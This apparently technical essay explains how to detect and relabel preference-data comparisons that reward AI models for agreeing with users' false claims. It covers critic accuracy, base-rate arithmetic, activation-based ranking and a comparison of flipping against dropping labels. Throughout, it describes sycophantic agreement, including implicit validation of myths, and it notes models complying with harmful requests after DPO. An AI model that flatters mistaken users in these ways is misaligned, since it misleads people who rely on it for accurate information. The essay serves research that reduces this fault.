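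A reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones can learn a bias toward agreement that no faulty label explains. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, on true and false claims. Agreement wins 87% of the pairs on true claims and 50% of those on false claims, so raters don't favour agreement when the user is wrong. But agreement wins about 68% of the pairs overall, and the model will score agreeing answers almost 0.8 points higher on both kinds of prompt. Flipping a faulty label would reduce this bias only by lowering the overall rate.

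The rule that only mixed pairs count may also fail because reward models generalise. If raters prefer warm answers to curt ones among those that agree with the user, the reward model may learn to reward warmth everywhere, which would favour agreement because agreeing answers tend to be warm. Blank and colleagues found that DPO on neutral data can make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues add that the predicted effects could change because real training only approximates their ideal compromise and an assistant may find answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

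Still, the theory suggests where to start relabeling. Labels on mixed pairs about false claims directly affect the choice between agreeing and correcting, and these pairs can be a small part of a dataset (about 1.4% of OLMo 3's). Among them, the most important labels are probably those for mistakes that the starting model sometimes agrees with and sometimes corrects, because a small gap in scores changes its behaviour most in those cases.

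Correcting the labels also avoids a difficulty with correcting the scores afterwards, as Shapira and colleagues propose to do by penalising agreement. Fein and colleagues tried another such correction, removing the direction associated with agreement from a reward model's internal activations. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or accepting other drawbacks.

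## How can the faulty comparisons be found?

A preference dataset doesn't record which users were mistaken, so a developer has to identify each user's claim, check it, and see how both answers respond to it. With hundreds of thousands of comparisons, a language model has to do most of the reading, and its mistakes can easily outnumber the faulty comparisons it finds.

### Five steps

The definition of a faulty comparison translates into a sequence:

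1. Extract the user's claim.
2. Decide whether it is false.
3. Classify each answer as agreeing with the claim, correcting it or doing neither.
4. Keep the mixed pairs.
5. Flag the mixed pairs whose label prefers the agreeing answer.

Only the first three steps require judgement, since the last two are routine. Those three can be done without the label, and it is safer to hide the label from the critic (the language model that checks claims and judges answers), which might otherwise defer to the rater. Blank and colleagues hid it when they audited OLMo 3's data, where similar steps narrow roughly 260,000 comparisons to about 400.

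Extracting the claim is difficult, partly because a prompt often contains several. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and that the flight there from London takes eight hours. One answer corrects the capital but accepts the flight time, and the other does the reverse. Whichever answer is labeled as preferred, swapping the two would remove one fault and create another. The Meta grader grades each answer by its worst failure. That is reasonable for measuring how often assistants go wrong, but it would hide this conflict, so a relabeler needs a separate verdict on every claim.

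### Deciding whether the claim is false

The most dependable check compares the user's claim with a verified answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, pairs each question that has a verified answer with a false claim that physicians have validated. A judge model first grades each response as correct or incorrect, then checks whether the incorrect ones side with the false claim. This separates deference from ordinary error. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a response that names Melbourne is wrong but doesn't defer to the user. The method suits comparisons built on exam questions or reference works, but most chat messages come with no verified answer.

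Retrieval can help the critic check obscure facts and recent events. The critic searches an encyclopedia or the web and judges the claim against the passages it finds. This can also introduce new errors. If a user says Sydney is the capital of Australia, a search will turn up pages that correctly call it the capital of New South Wales, and a careless critic could take them as support for the user. The critic also has to consider dates, because a claim about who holds an office may have been true when the user wrote it.

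The easiest option is to rely on the critic's existing knowledge. For each claim, the Meta grader writes its own reference notes on whether the claim is valid and why, how open the user seems to feedback, and what harm would likely result from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting. It then grades the answer against these notes. If the critic has learned the same myth as the user, though, the notes will be wrong and the faulty comparison will go undetected.

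Some evidence suggests that critics are weakest on the errors they cannot fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in a strong model's answers, for example by swapping the name of one programming library for another. A smaller model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with feedback describing the error and once without. The researchers kept only the cases in which the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other did not, so that each pair had a right choice. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it couldn't.

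A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of cases when the smaller model had written the revisions and 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash had. The judge could also declare a tie, so not every failure was a vote for the wrong answer. In real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less reliable because human annotators often disagreed with the automated check that decided which revision had fixed the problem. The errors in this experiment were the assistant's, not the user's, but picking the sound answer from two fluent ones is much the same task. These results suggest that a critic shouldn't be the only check on difficult claims.

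A developer can combine the methods by using verified answers where they exist, retrieval for the rest, and the critic's memory only for common knowledge. Having the critic state the correct fact also helps, because a person can check an answer such as "Canberra" in seconds but would have to redo the research if the critic only said "false".

### Comparisons to leave alone

Most claims people make to an assistant are not clear factual mistakes, and the seven validity labels of Bhattacharjee and colleagues are useful for excluding them. The examples in the table below are theirs, except in the row on religion and values. The last column applies the definition of a faulty comparison.

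| Validity label | Example of a claim | What a relabeler should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun | Leave alone, since agreement is right |
| Partially valid | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet | Usually leave alone, since a good answer agrees in part |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space | Continue to the next step |
| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis | Leave alone, since evidence is lacking but does not refute it |
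| Contested | Remote work is more productive | Leave alone, since informed people disagree |
| Religious or value-based | A statement of faith or moral principle | Leave alone, since evidence cannot settle it |
| Unverifiable | My boss yelled at me today | Leave alone, since nobody else can check it |

In the Meta scheme, unverifiable claims are "grounded" by default and "distorted" if they have features that would worry a mental health professional, such as a belief that large groups are plotting against the user. An assistant that endorses a distorted claim may do harm, but a relabeler cannot point to a fact that would overrule the rater, so comparisons involving such claims need a different kind of review.

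Invalid claims are easy to confuse with unsupported ones. In one of Meta's test prompts, a student claims that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The reference annotation for the claim is "invalid", but the accompanying explanation is that the statistic is unsupported. This may not matter much for a benchmark, since the assistant should object either way. But a relabeler who flips labels on such "invalid" claims could train a model to deny things that nobody has disproved.

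Fiction needs an exemption as well. If a user asks for a story set in an Australia whose capital is Sydney, an assistant that writes one has not made a factual mistake. The Meta scheme counts an endorsement only when the model speaks as itself, which excludes fictional characters and text written on the user's behalf. The exclusion for text written on the user's behalf is hard to apply consistently, because the scheme also treats drafting a document that exaggerates the user's qualifications as a form of silent agreement.

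If both answers in a pair agree with the mistaken user, the pair should stay as it is or go to someone who can write a new answer.

### Judging what each answer does

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses a simple prompt for this step, in which a judge model decides whether the answer adopts the user's premise, disputes it, or does neither. Evasions and refusals count as neither. The prompt doesn't cover whether the premise is true, so it works only after a separate check of the claim.

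The Meta grader makes finer distinctions, with seven response types scored from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The next table illustrates them with invented replies to the user who wants to visit parliament in Sydney and sorts them into the categories a relabeler needs.

| Response type | Illustrative reply | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong challenge | The capital is Canberra, and parliament sits there | Correcting |
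| Soft challenge | It may be worth checking, as I think parliament is in Canberra | Correcting |
| Clarifying questions | Do you mean the parliament of New South Wales? | Neither |
| Neutral | General advice about visiting parliaments | Neither |
| Omission | An itinerary for Sydney that never mentions the capital | Doubtful |
| Implicit validation | Seeing parliament will be the highlight of your days in Sydney | Agreeing |
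| Explicit validation | Yes, Sydney is the capital | Agreeing |

Implicit validation is the easiest type to miss. In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the assistant replies that there are various theories and that the issue is complex and still debated. The assistant never says that vaccines cause autism, but it treats a settled scientific question as open, and the experts marked the reply as clearly sycophantic. A keyword search for phrases like "you're right" would miss it.

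The critic's judgement also depends on how the conversation is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it arrives as the next message in a chat than when both positions appear side by side for evaluation. Detailed reasoning made the models easier to persuade even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did. It therefore seems sensible to give the critic the whole exchange as a document to assess, with both answers visible and the user's claim restated neutrally. For example, "the user claims that Sydney is the capital" puts less pressure on the critic than the user's own excited message.

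### How accurate are model judges?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their grader in two ways. First, three of them labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement, discussed their disagreements and then finalised their labels. The grader matched the majority on 275 of the 299 answers (91.97%). It flagged all 131 answers that the majority considered faulty, but also 24 of the 168 that the majority considered acceptable, so about 84.5% of its flags were right.

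The other test used 126 examples that experts had selected and annotated. The grader's prompt included 27 of these as demonstrations, and the grader had not seen the other 99. It matched the experts' yes-or-no judgement on 92 of those 99, or 92.9%. Its errors mostly came from confusing similar response types, such as implicit and explicit validation, or neutral replies and clarifying questions. These confusions would do little harm in relabeling, because both types in each pair fall under the same stance.

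Both results probably make the grader look somewhat better than it is. The annotators discussed their labels, which removes some of the disagreement that independent annotators would have had. Accuracy was also lower on harder cases, at 78.6% where the three annotators split two to one, compared with 93.3% where all three agreed.

A smaller test gave a less favourable result. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, compared its sycophancy judge with human annotators on 50 answers, and they agreed on 78%. The published precision and recall imply that the judge caught 25 of 31 faulty answers and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. These rates are rough because the sample is so small, but wrongly flagging about a quarter of acceptable answers would be a serious problem in a large dataset.

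Judges also disagree with one another. When Meta had three models grade the same 28,402 answers from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of them gave the same yes-or-no verdict on only 71% to 78% of the answers. Two graders that were each right 92% of the time could differ on at most 16%, so at least one grader in every pair must be less accurate on this data than the validation suggests. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, the two main judges disagreed in 23.2% of single-turn cases and 19.8% of multi-turn ones, and a third model broke the tie. Those figures include disagreements about where in the reasoning the sycophancy began, so the judges disagreed less often about whether it was present.

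### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take an illustrative dataset of 100,000 comparisons, of which 2,000 are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty ones and correctly clears 92% of the others:

- faulty comparisons flagged: 0.90 × 2,000 = 1,800
- sound comparisons flagged: 0.08 × 98,000 = 7,840
- precision: 1,800 / 9,640 = 18.7%

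A developer who flipped all 9,640 flagged labels would correct 1,800 and make 7,840 correct ones wrong. If only about 0.15% of the comparisons were faulty, as in OLMo 3's dataset, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags would be right.

For the same reason, Meta's 84.5% precision doesn't apply here. It was measured on a set in which 44% of the answers were faulty, and it concerns single answers. The verdict on a comparison depends on both answers, so a false alarm on either can change it. Suppose neither answer in a pair is faulty and the grader wrongly flags each with probability 14.3% (24 out of 168), independently of the other. It would then flag only the preferred answer in 12.2% of such pairs, more than the 8.8% it actually flagged in HH-RLHF or the 10.9% in Chatbot Arena. The real error rate on these pairs is probably lower, partly because a mistaken verdict on the claim would tend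 to affect both answers, but a good share of the actual flags could still be false alarms. Since false alarms should fall about equally on preferred and rejected answers, they would also make raters look more neutral than they are.

Narrowing the search before running the detector greatly improves its precision. Suppose the first four steps reduce the illustrative dataset to 6,000 apparent mixed pairs on checked claims, including 1,900 of the 2,000 faulty comparisons. The same detector now flags 1,710 faulty comparisons and 328 sound ones, which raises its precision to 84%. However, the first four steps also remove 100 faulty comparisons before they reach the detector.

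This calculation is optimistic in one respect. The remaining comparisons are harder because the easy ones, such as requests for a recipe or a line of code, are gone. If the detector clears only 80% of the sound pairs in this group, it flags the other 820 and its precision falls to 68%, which is still more than three times the original figure.

Requiring two critics to agree is another way to cut false alarms. If their errors were independent, two critics with the original accuracy would both flag 1,620 of the 2,000 faulty comparisons and about 627 sound ones, for a precision of 72% on the full dataset. But language models share many misconceptions, so the second critic adds less than this. A second critic that relies on retrieved evidence is likely to be more useful than one that also relies on memory.

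### Ranking comparisons by internal activations

Asking a critic about every comparison is slow, and the developer has to know what to ask. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) search for the comparisons behind a behaviour using a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They developed the method on OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. After DPO training, OLMo 2 had begun to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit.

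The method starts with prompts to which the model responds differently before and after DPO. For each one, Xiao and Aranguri feed both responses through the earlier model, average the activations over each response, and subtract one average from the other. Writing a(x) for the average activations on response x, this gives a behaviour vector:

b = a(response after training) − a(response before training)

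They do the same for every comparison in the dataset:

d = a(chosen response) − a(rejected response)

A comparison's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

score = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

The dot product b · d multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and |b| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The score runs from −1 to 1. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the trained model's behaviour differs from its earlier behaviour.

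Suppose the vectors had only two entries, the first for agreement and the second for warmth, and let b = (2, 1). A chosen answer that is both more agreeable and warmer, with d = (4, 2), scores 1. One that is only warmer, with d = (0, 3), scores 0.45. One that is less agreeable and cooler, with d = (−4, −2), scores −1. Real vectors have thousands of entries, and nobody knows in advance what each one stands for.

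To find the source of the harmful compliance, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts and used the average to rank all 378,341 comparisons in OLMo 2's DPO data. In many of the top-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused it. When they removed these comparisons or swapped their labels and retrained the model, the harmful compliance became less common.

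| Method | Cost of ranking 378,341 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Activation ranking | about $30 |
| Gradient comparison | about $320 |
| LLM judge | about $500 |

The gradient method estimates how each comparison would change the model's weights and looks for changes like those caused by known bad examples. The judge rated how toxic the chosen and rejected responses were and ranked comparisons by the difference. The $30 covers 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor, but not the search for suitable prompts. To find those, Xiao and Aranguri began with 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 responses to each from each of two versions of the model, both with and without the added instruction, for a total of 3.2 million responses. A judge model also had to rate them all.

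The ranking can help find a source of bad labels as well as individual ones. About 0.8% of all comparisons ranked in the top 3,000, compared with 1.9% of those whose chosen response came from the model InternLM-2.5-20B. In a dataset with human labels, a developer could look for similar concentrations among raters or batches of work.

The main difficulty for relabeling is that the score is computed without checking any facts. If a chosen answer agrees with a user who is right, d may point in almost the same direction as in a faulty comparison, unless the activations also encode that the claim is true. Two answers also tend to differ in many ways at once, as Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out about preference data in general in *From Weights to Words*, so d mixes agreement with length, tone and other differences. The cosine also ignores the magnitude of the vectors, so a comparison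 with d = (0.4, 0.2) gets the same score as one with d = (4, 2).

The scores in OLMo 2's data also formed a roughly bell-shaped curve around zero, with no obvious gap where a threshold could be set. A stricter threshold may not help much. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained small classifiers on activations to predict which of two answers people prefer. The classifiers were 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate when comparing two answers than when judging one alone. However, keeping only their most confident predictions barely improved precision.

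Yang and colleagues applied activations to sycophancy more directly, building a direction from 450 multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and language research. The agreeing and disagreeing replies differed only in the final letter. Because the questions concern opinions, the direction measures agreement, whether or not the user is mistaken. Yang and colleagues describe high scores on it as suggestive, not as proof that the data caused anything. Xiao and Aranguri tested their ranking on only one harmful behaviour in one family of models, and an attempt to use activation ranking against sycophancy has since failed.

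Other methods look for inconsistent labels. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows a language model two records whose labels seem to contradict each other and asks which one, if either, followed the guidelines. This could find a rater who preferred Sydney where others preferred Canberra, but it would miss a mistake that every rater made, because the labels would agree.

### Critics that favour agreement themselves

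A critic trained to be a pleasant assistant may share the bias it is supposed to detect, as Gemma's judgements under Anthropic's principles suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the wording of the critic's instructions can make this worse, in an experiment on the rubrics an AI judge uses to decide what to reward.

They began with about 3,600 values observed in real conversations with AI models and narrowed them to 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The instructions to Claude never mentioned sycophancy, but several of the rubrics reward it under other names. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that validate the user's views and penalises those that challenge them. The social harmony rubric favours answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the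 user is factually wrong".

For each value, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote a rubric that prioritised its opposite. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each of the 40 rubrics, with an AI judge scoring its answers. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Training on the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training on its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall gap grew steadily during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500.

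The average effect is modest, and part of it comes from the opposing rubrics, which pushed agreement below the 37.89% reached with a neutral judge. Emphasising the values raised agreement about two points above that level. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values because they seemed likely to produce an effect, and 20 values picked at random moved agreement in both directions, so the experiment doesn't establish how common such rubrics are. It does show that an ordinary request for supportive answers can make a judge reward agreement with a mistaken user.

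The safest course is to keep such values out of the critic's instructions. Asking which answer is better can lead the critic to weigh warmth against accuracy, much as the original rater may have done. Asking whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and whether the answer says it is, leaves less room for preference. A developer can also test the critic beforehand on pairs whose correct labels are known, including some in which the user is right, to see whether it leans toward agreement or objects too readily.

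People still need to check a random sample of the flags. If 160 out of 200 are right, the detector's precision is probably between 74% and 85%. Missed faults are harder to count. In the narrowed search above, 290 faulty comparisons would remain among nearly 98,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three.

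## Should a faulty comparison be flipped, dropped or given less weight?

Flipping a faulty label changes a reward model about twice as much as dropping it, but flipping a correct label by mistake does an equal amount of harm. Dropping is therefore safer when the detector may be inaccurate, and flipping makes sense only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Several groups have retrained models after flipping labels, dropping them, or both, but they were fixing other faults, such as labels that reward compliance with harmful requests.

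### The effect on the score gap

If the agreeing answer wins 60 of 100 mixed pairs on false claims, those 60 labels are faulty. In the idealized theory of Shapira and colleagues, a reward model fitted to all 100 labels scores agreeing answers higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. Now suppose a developer correctly identifies 20 of the 60 faulty labels.

Flipping the 20 faulty comparisons turns 20 wins for agreement into 20 wins for correction. Dropping them removes the 20 wins for agreement without adding any for correction, and halving their weight makes them count as 10 wins for agreement. The last column of the table shows how often an assistant that agreed with the mistaken user 30% of the time before training would agree after training, at an optimization strength of 2.

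| Treatment of the 20 labels | Wins for agreement | Wins for correction | Score gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | +0.41 | 49% |
| Halve the weight | 50 | 40 | +0.22 | 40% |
| Drop | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30% |
| Flip | 40 | 60 | −0.41 | 16% |

To bring the gap to zero, the developer could flip 10 labels, drop 20 or halve the weight of 40.

Dropping faulty comparisons also shifts the balance towards correction, because it removes only labels that favour siding with the mistaken user. If the developer found and dropped all 60 faulty labels, the remaining 40 would all favour correction. In theory the gap would then fall without limit, as it would if the developer had flipped all 60. Flipping and dropping differ most when the detector misses many faulty comparisons, because only a flipped label can offset one that the detector missed.

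### How sure the detector has to be

The 20 labels above were all wrong, but a real detector also flags sound ones. Let p be the probability that a flagged label is wrong, which across all flags is the detector's precision. Count a label that points the right way as +1 and one that points the wrong way as −1. The expected signal from a flagged comparison is then

- kept: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- given weight w: w × (1 − 2p)
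- dropped: 0
- flipped: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Flipping is better than dropping when 2p − 1 is above zero, which means p must exceed one half. The next table uses the detector's precision on the illustrative dataset of 100,000 comparisons, which was 19% on the full dataset, 84% after a narrower search, and 68% if the remaining pairs were harder to judge.

| Precision (p) | Kept | Half weight | Dropped | Flipped |
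|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | +0.62 | +0.31 | 0 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 68% | −0.36 | −0.18 | 0 | +0.36 |
| 84% | −0.68 | −0.34 | 0 | +0.68 |

Dropping is never the best choice by this measure. Keeping the label is better when p, the detector's precision, is below one half, and flipping it is better when p is above one half. The argument for dropping is that nobody knows p exactly. If a hand check of 200 flags finds 110 faulty comparisons, p is probably between 48% and 62%, so flipping could help or hurt, and dropping avoids that risk by giving up the possible gain.

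A 50% threshold is also too low if a wrong flip does more harm than a right flip does good. The user will have been right in some of the wrongly flagged comparisons, and flipping those trains the reward model to favour contradicting users who are right. If a wrong flip does c times as much harm as a right flip does good, flipping is better than dropping only when the detector's precision, p, is above c / (1 + c). For c = 3, that is 75%, so flipping is better with a detector that has 84% precision but not with one that has 68%.

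Agreement with the user is a poor reason by itself to flip a comparison, because the user is often right. In Blank and colleagues' counts for OLMo 3, the agreeing answer won about 2,100 mixed pairs on true, false and unverifiable stances. Only about 400 of those pairs involved a false stance, so a developer who flipped all 2,100 would be right 19% of the time.

### Letting the probability set the label

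A soft label avoids the choice between three fixed treatments by putting p into the loss. Write Δ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Then

loss = −(1 − p) × log σ(Δ) − p × log σ(−Δ)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the recorded label, and the second is the loss on the flipped one. Their sum is lowest when the reward model gives the chosen response a probability of 1 − p of winning. Suppose a rater preferred the answer that plans a trip to parliament in Sydney, and the critic's estimate of the probability that this label is wrong is p = 0.8. The loss is then lowest when the Sydney answer has a 20% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score 1.39 points below the Canberra answer's. At p = 0.5 the loss is lowest when the scores are equal, and at p = 0.2 when the Sydney answer is 1.39 points ahead.

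When the two scores start out equal, a soft label's gradient is 1 − 2p times that of an ordinary label, where p is the probability that the comparison is faulty. The soft label therefore has the same initial effect as keeping the comparison when p is 0, dropping it when p is 0.5, and flipping it when p is 1. For values of p between 0 and 1, it also stops pushing the scores apart once the gap between them reaches a target, whereas an ordinary label, flipped or not, keeps widening the gap. But p has to be accurate. If a critic reports 95% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its soft labels will be nearly as drastic as full flips. A developer can correct for this by grouping flags by reported confidence, checking a sample from each group by hand, and using the share found to be faulty as p.

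Soft labels are an established way to handle noisy data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied them to comparisons whose labels looked doubtful in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They used the same formula, but with a smoothing parameter instead of an estimate for each comparison.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate error rate for each comparison while they train the assistant. Their method modifies DPO. Let P be the probability, according to the model in training, that the recorded winner is truly better, and let ε be the chance that something corrupted the rater's judgement on this pair. The probability of seeing the recorded label is then

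(1 − ε) × P + ε × (1 − P)

and the loss is minus the log of this number. With ε at 0 this is ordinary DPO. At 0.5 the expression equals one half whatever the model does, so the comparison has no effect, and above 0.5 the comparison pushes the other way. Xu and colleagues prove that if the values of ε are accurate, training on corrupted labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones. Two older variants, cDPO and rDPO, assume one error rate for the whole dataset, which makes a label that favours Canberra exactly as suspect as one that favours Sydney.

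This method would probably not find faulty comparisons by itself. Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is to the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. None of these features measures whether the user is right. They are also designed to stay the same if the two answers are swapped, so the Canberra comparison gets the same ε whichever answer the rater picked.

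The method therefore depends on P, the model's own estimate of which answer the label should favour, and that estimate may already lean toward agreement. With ε at 0.2, a label to which the model gives a 90% probability keeps 73% of its usual effect on training, while one to which it gives 10% keeps only 23%. A model inclined to agree with users would give less weight to the labels that favour correcting them. For this fault, the probability needs to come from a critic that has checked the user's claim.

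### What else a flipped label teaches

A label ranks whole answers. Suppose the Sydney answer is a friendly, detailed itinerary and the correcting answer reads, in full, "No, it's Canberra." Flipping the label trains the reward model to prefer the true answer, but also to prefer a curt answer that ignores the request for help with the trip. If 15 of 20 flipped comparisons look like this, the dataset gains 15 examples that favour curt answers, all on prompts where the user is mistaken. Thousands of other comparisons may favour fuller answers, so the reward model would probably still prefer them in general, but it could learn to prefer blunt answers when the user is mistaken.

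The side effect can be larger when developers also use the chosen responses as examples to imitate. In their benchmark, Yeh and Li first fine-tune each model on the chosen responses and then train it with DPO. If a developer flips the Canberra comparison in such a pipeline, the fine-tuning trains the assistant to write "No, it's Canberra."

Dropping the comparison avoids both problems. A developer could also avoid them by writing a better answer that kindly tells the user the capital is Canberra and plans the trip there, then pairing it with the Sydney itinerary. This takes more work per comparison but is feasible if a dataset contains only a few hundred clear cases. If neither option is practical, the developer could flip only the comparisons whose correcting answer is good enough to serve as an example.

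*From Constitutions to Control* describes a way to keep a reward model from rewarding sycophancy without relabeling the data. Its reward model adds up scores for named behaviours, each multiplied by a coefficient fitted to the preference data. When the coefficient for sycophancy was positive, the researchers also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours could not have positive coefficients, and they report qualitatively similar results in their other analyses. Sycophancy can then lower an answer's score or leave it unchanged, while full, friendly answers can still score higher. The constraint affects only behaviours named in the rubric, and its effect depends on how well the grader can score them.

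### Retraining after removing a specific fault

Xiao and Aranguri ran the most direct test of dropping against flipping. They targeted OLMo 2's compliance with some harmful requests. They ranked the comparisons by activations, either dropped the top-ranked ones or switched their labels, and then repeated all of DPO training. As a control, they did the same with random comparisons.

The table shows how often the retrained model complied with harmful requests. Without any change to the data, it complied 7.63% of the time.

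| Comparisons changed | Top-ranked, dropped | Random, dropped | Top-ranked, switched | Random, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.78% | 6.38% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 8.18% | 6.33% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 6.67% | 1.66% | 4.96% |

Dropping 30,000 comparisons cut harmful compliance by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. The advantage of switching looks smaller when random controls are considered, since switching 30,000 labels at random also cut harmful compliance by 35%. This may be because reversing 8% of the dataset weakens whatever DPO teaches. Compared with their random controls, targeted dropping lowered compliance by 57% and targeted switching by 67%. Measured in percentage points against the same controls, dropping had the slightly larger effect, 3.8 against 3.3.

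The results for the smaller batches don't fit the simple arithmetic, in which switching a label should do twice as much as dropping the comparison. At 3,000 comparisons, dropping did twice as much as switching, and at 12,000, targeted switching did worse than random switching. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of corrected labels may be needed to overcome the noise. This may not hold for every way of choosing the comparisons. When they ranked comparisons by gradients instead of activations, switching 12,000 labels reduced compliance to 2.57%, while dropping the same comparisons reduced it to 3.10%.

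Switching many labels did modest harm. With 30,000 switched, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, fell from 72.5% to 68.2%, and its refusals of safe requests on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 11.2%. Random switching produced almost the same figures, 68.5% and 10.8%, so the harm seems to depend on how many labels are switched, not which ones. Dropping 30,000 comparisons left the mathematics score unchanged and raised refusals to 9.2%, a rise that could be chance. A developer repairing faulty comparisons would usually change far fewer labels, so the harm should be smaller. But switching only 3,000 also brought little benefit.

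The largest reduction in harmful compliance came from dropping whole sources. Twenty language models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri removed everything that came from the four most over-represented among the top-ranked comparisons. With the best of their rankings, harmful compliance fell by 85%, to 1.17%, with no loss on the mathematics test.

Another experiment found that flipping a few comparisons can have a large effect on a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a short list of features. They had a language model describe each feature in words and estimated which features predicted people's votes. On Chatbot Arena, refusing the user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of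 the refusals that lost were appropriate responses to requests for toxic content.

Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 comparisons that showed this feature most strongly and trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on the modified data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Overall performance did not decline. The fault was unusually severe, since the original reward model did far worse than chance, and the retrained model still got most of the safety questions wrong. The experiment also didn't test dropping the same comparisons, so it doesn't show that flipping them works better.

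The method behind it would have trouble with false user claims. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. They also computed the features from the two answers without the prompt, where the user's claim usually appears. The method might still find a feature for "agrees with the user", but it would cover both correct and mistaken users.

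### Retraining after a general clean-up

Earlier work dealt with wrong labels of every kind. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the models' score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses for each comparison. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training data, meaning that the models on balance preferred the response the rater had rejected. In one such comparison, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one gives several sensible tips.

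GPT-4 labeled a held-out set to check whether these labels were wrong. Among the 500 comparisons with the most negative gaps, it agreed with the original label only 16.4% of the time. If GPT-4 was always right, p was about 84% for these comparisons, well above the threshold for flipping. Among comparisons with gaps near zero, it agreed 54.4% of the time. On the same assumption, p was about 46% there, and flipping would be slightly worse than doing nothing. The retraining results fit this pattern. A reward model trained only on the tenth of the data with the lowest gaps predicted held-out labels worse than chance, and flipping the labels in that tenth made the model considerably better.

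Wang and colleagues then trained assistants with the repaired reward models and had GPT-4 Turbo compare these assistants with one trained the ordinary way. Some versions added a margin, which trains the reward model toward a wider score gap where the ten models strongly agreed with the label.

| Repair | Aggressive prompts: wins / losses | Requests for help: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the lowest 10% | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
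| Flip the lowest 10%, add margin | 59% / 6% | 28% / 16% |
| Soft labels below zero, add margin | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% |

Flipping helped a lot on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. On ordinary requests for help, where most false user claims would turn up, flipping alone produced no net gain. Soft labels did about as well as flipping, and the 100 helpfulness prompts are too few to show which is better. Wang and colleagues say both techniques depend on the developer accurately identifying the noisy comparisons.

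Yeh and Li compared the treatments on a larger scale. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version with DPO, and scored the resulting assistants with a reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning. Five of their detectors come in two versions, one that removes the flagged comparisons and one that flips them, which gives 20 cases across the four datasets. Removal had a higher average score than flipping in 16 of them. Removal also scored higher than leaving the data alone in 13 of the 20 cases, and flipping did so in only 3.

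Their best detector was a majority vote of six public reward models:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged comparisons removed | Flagged comparisons flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

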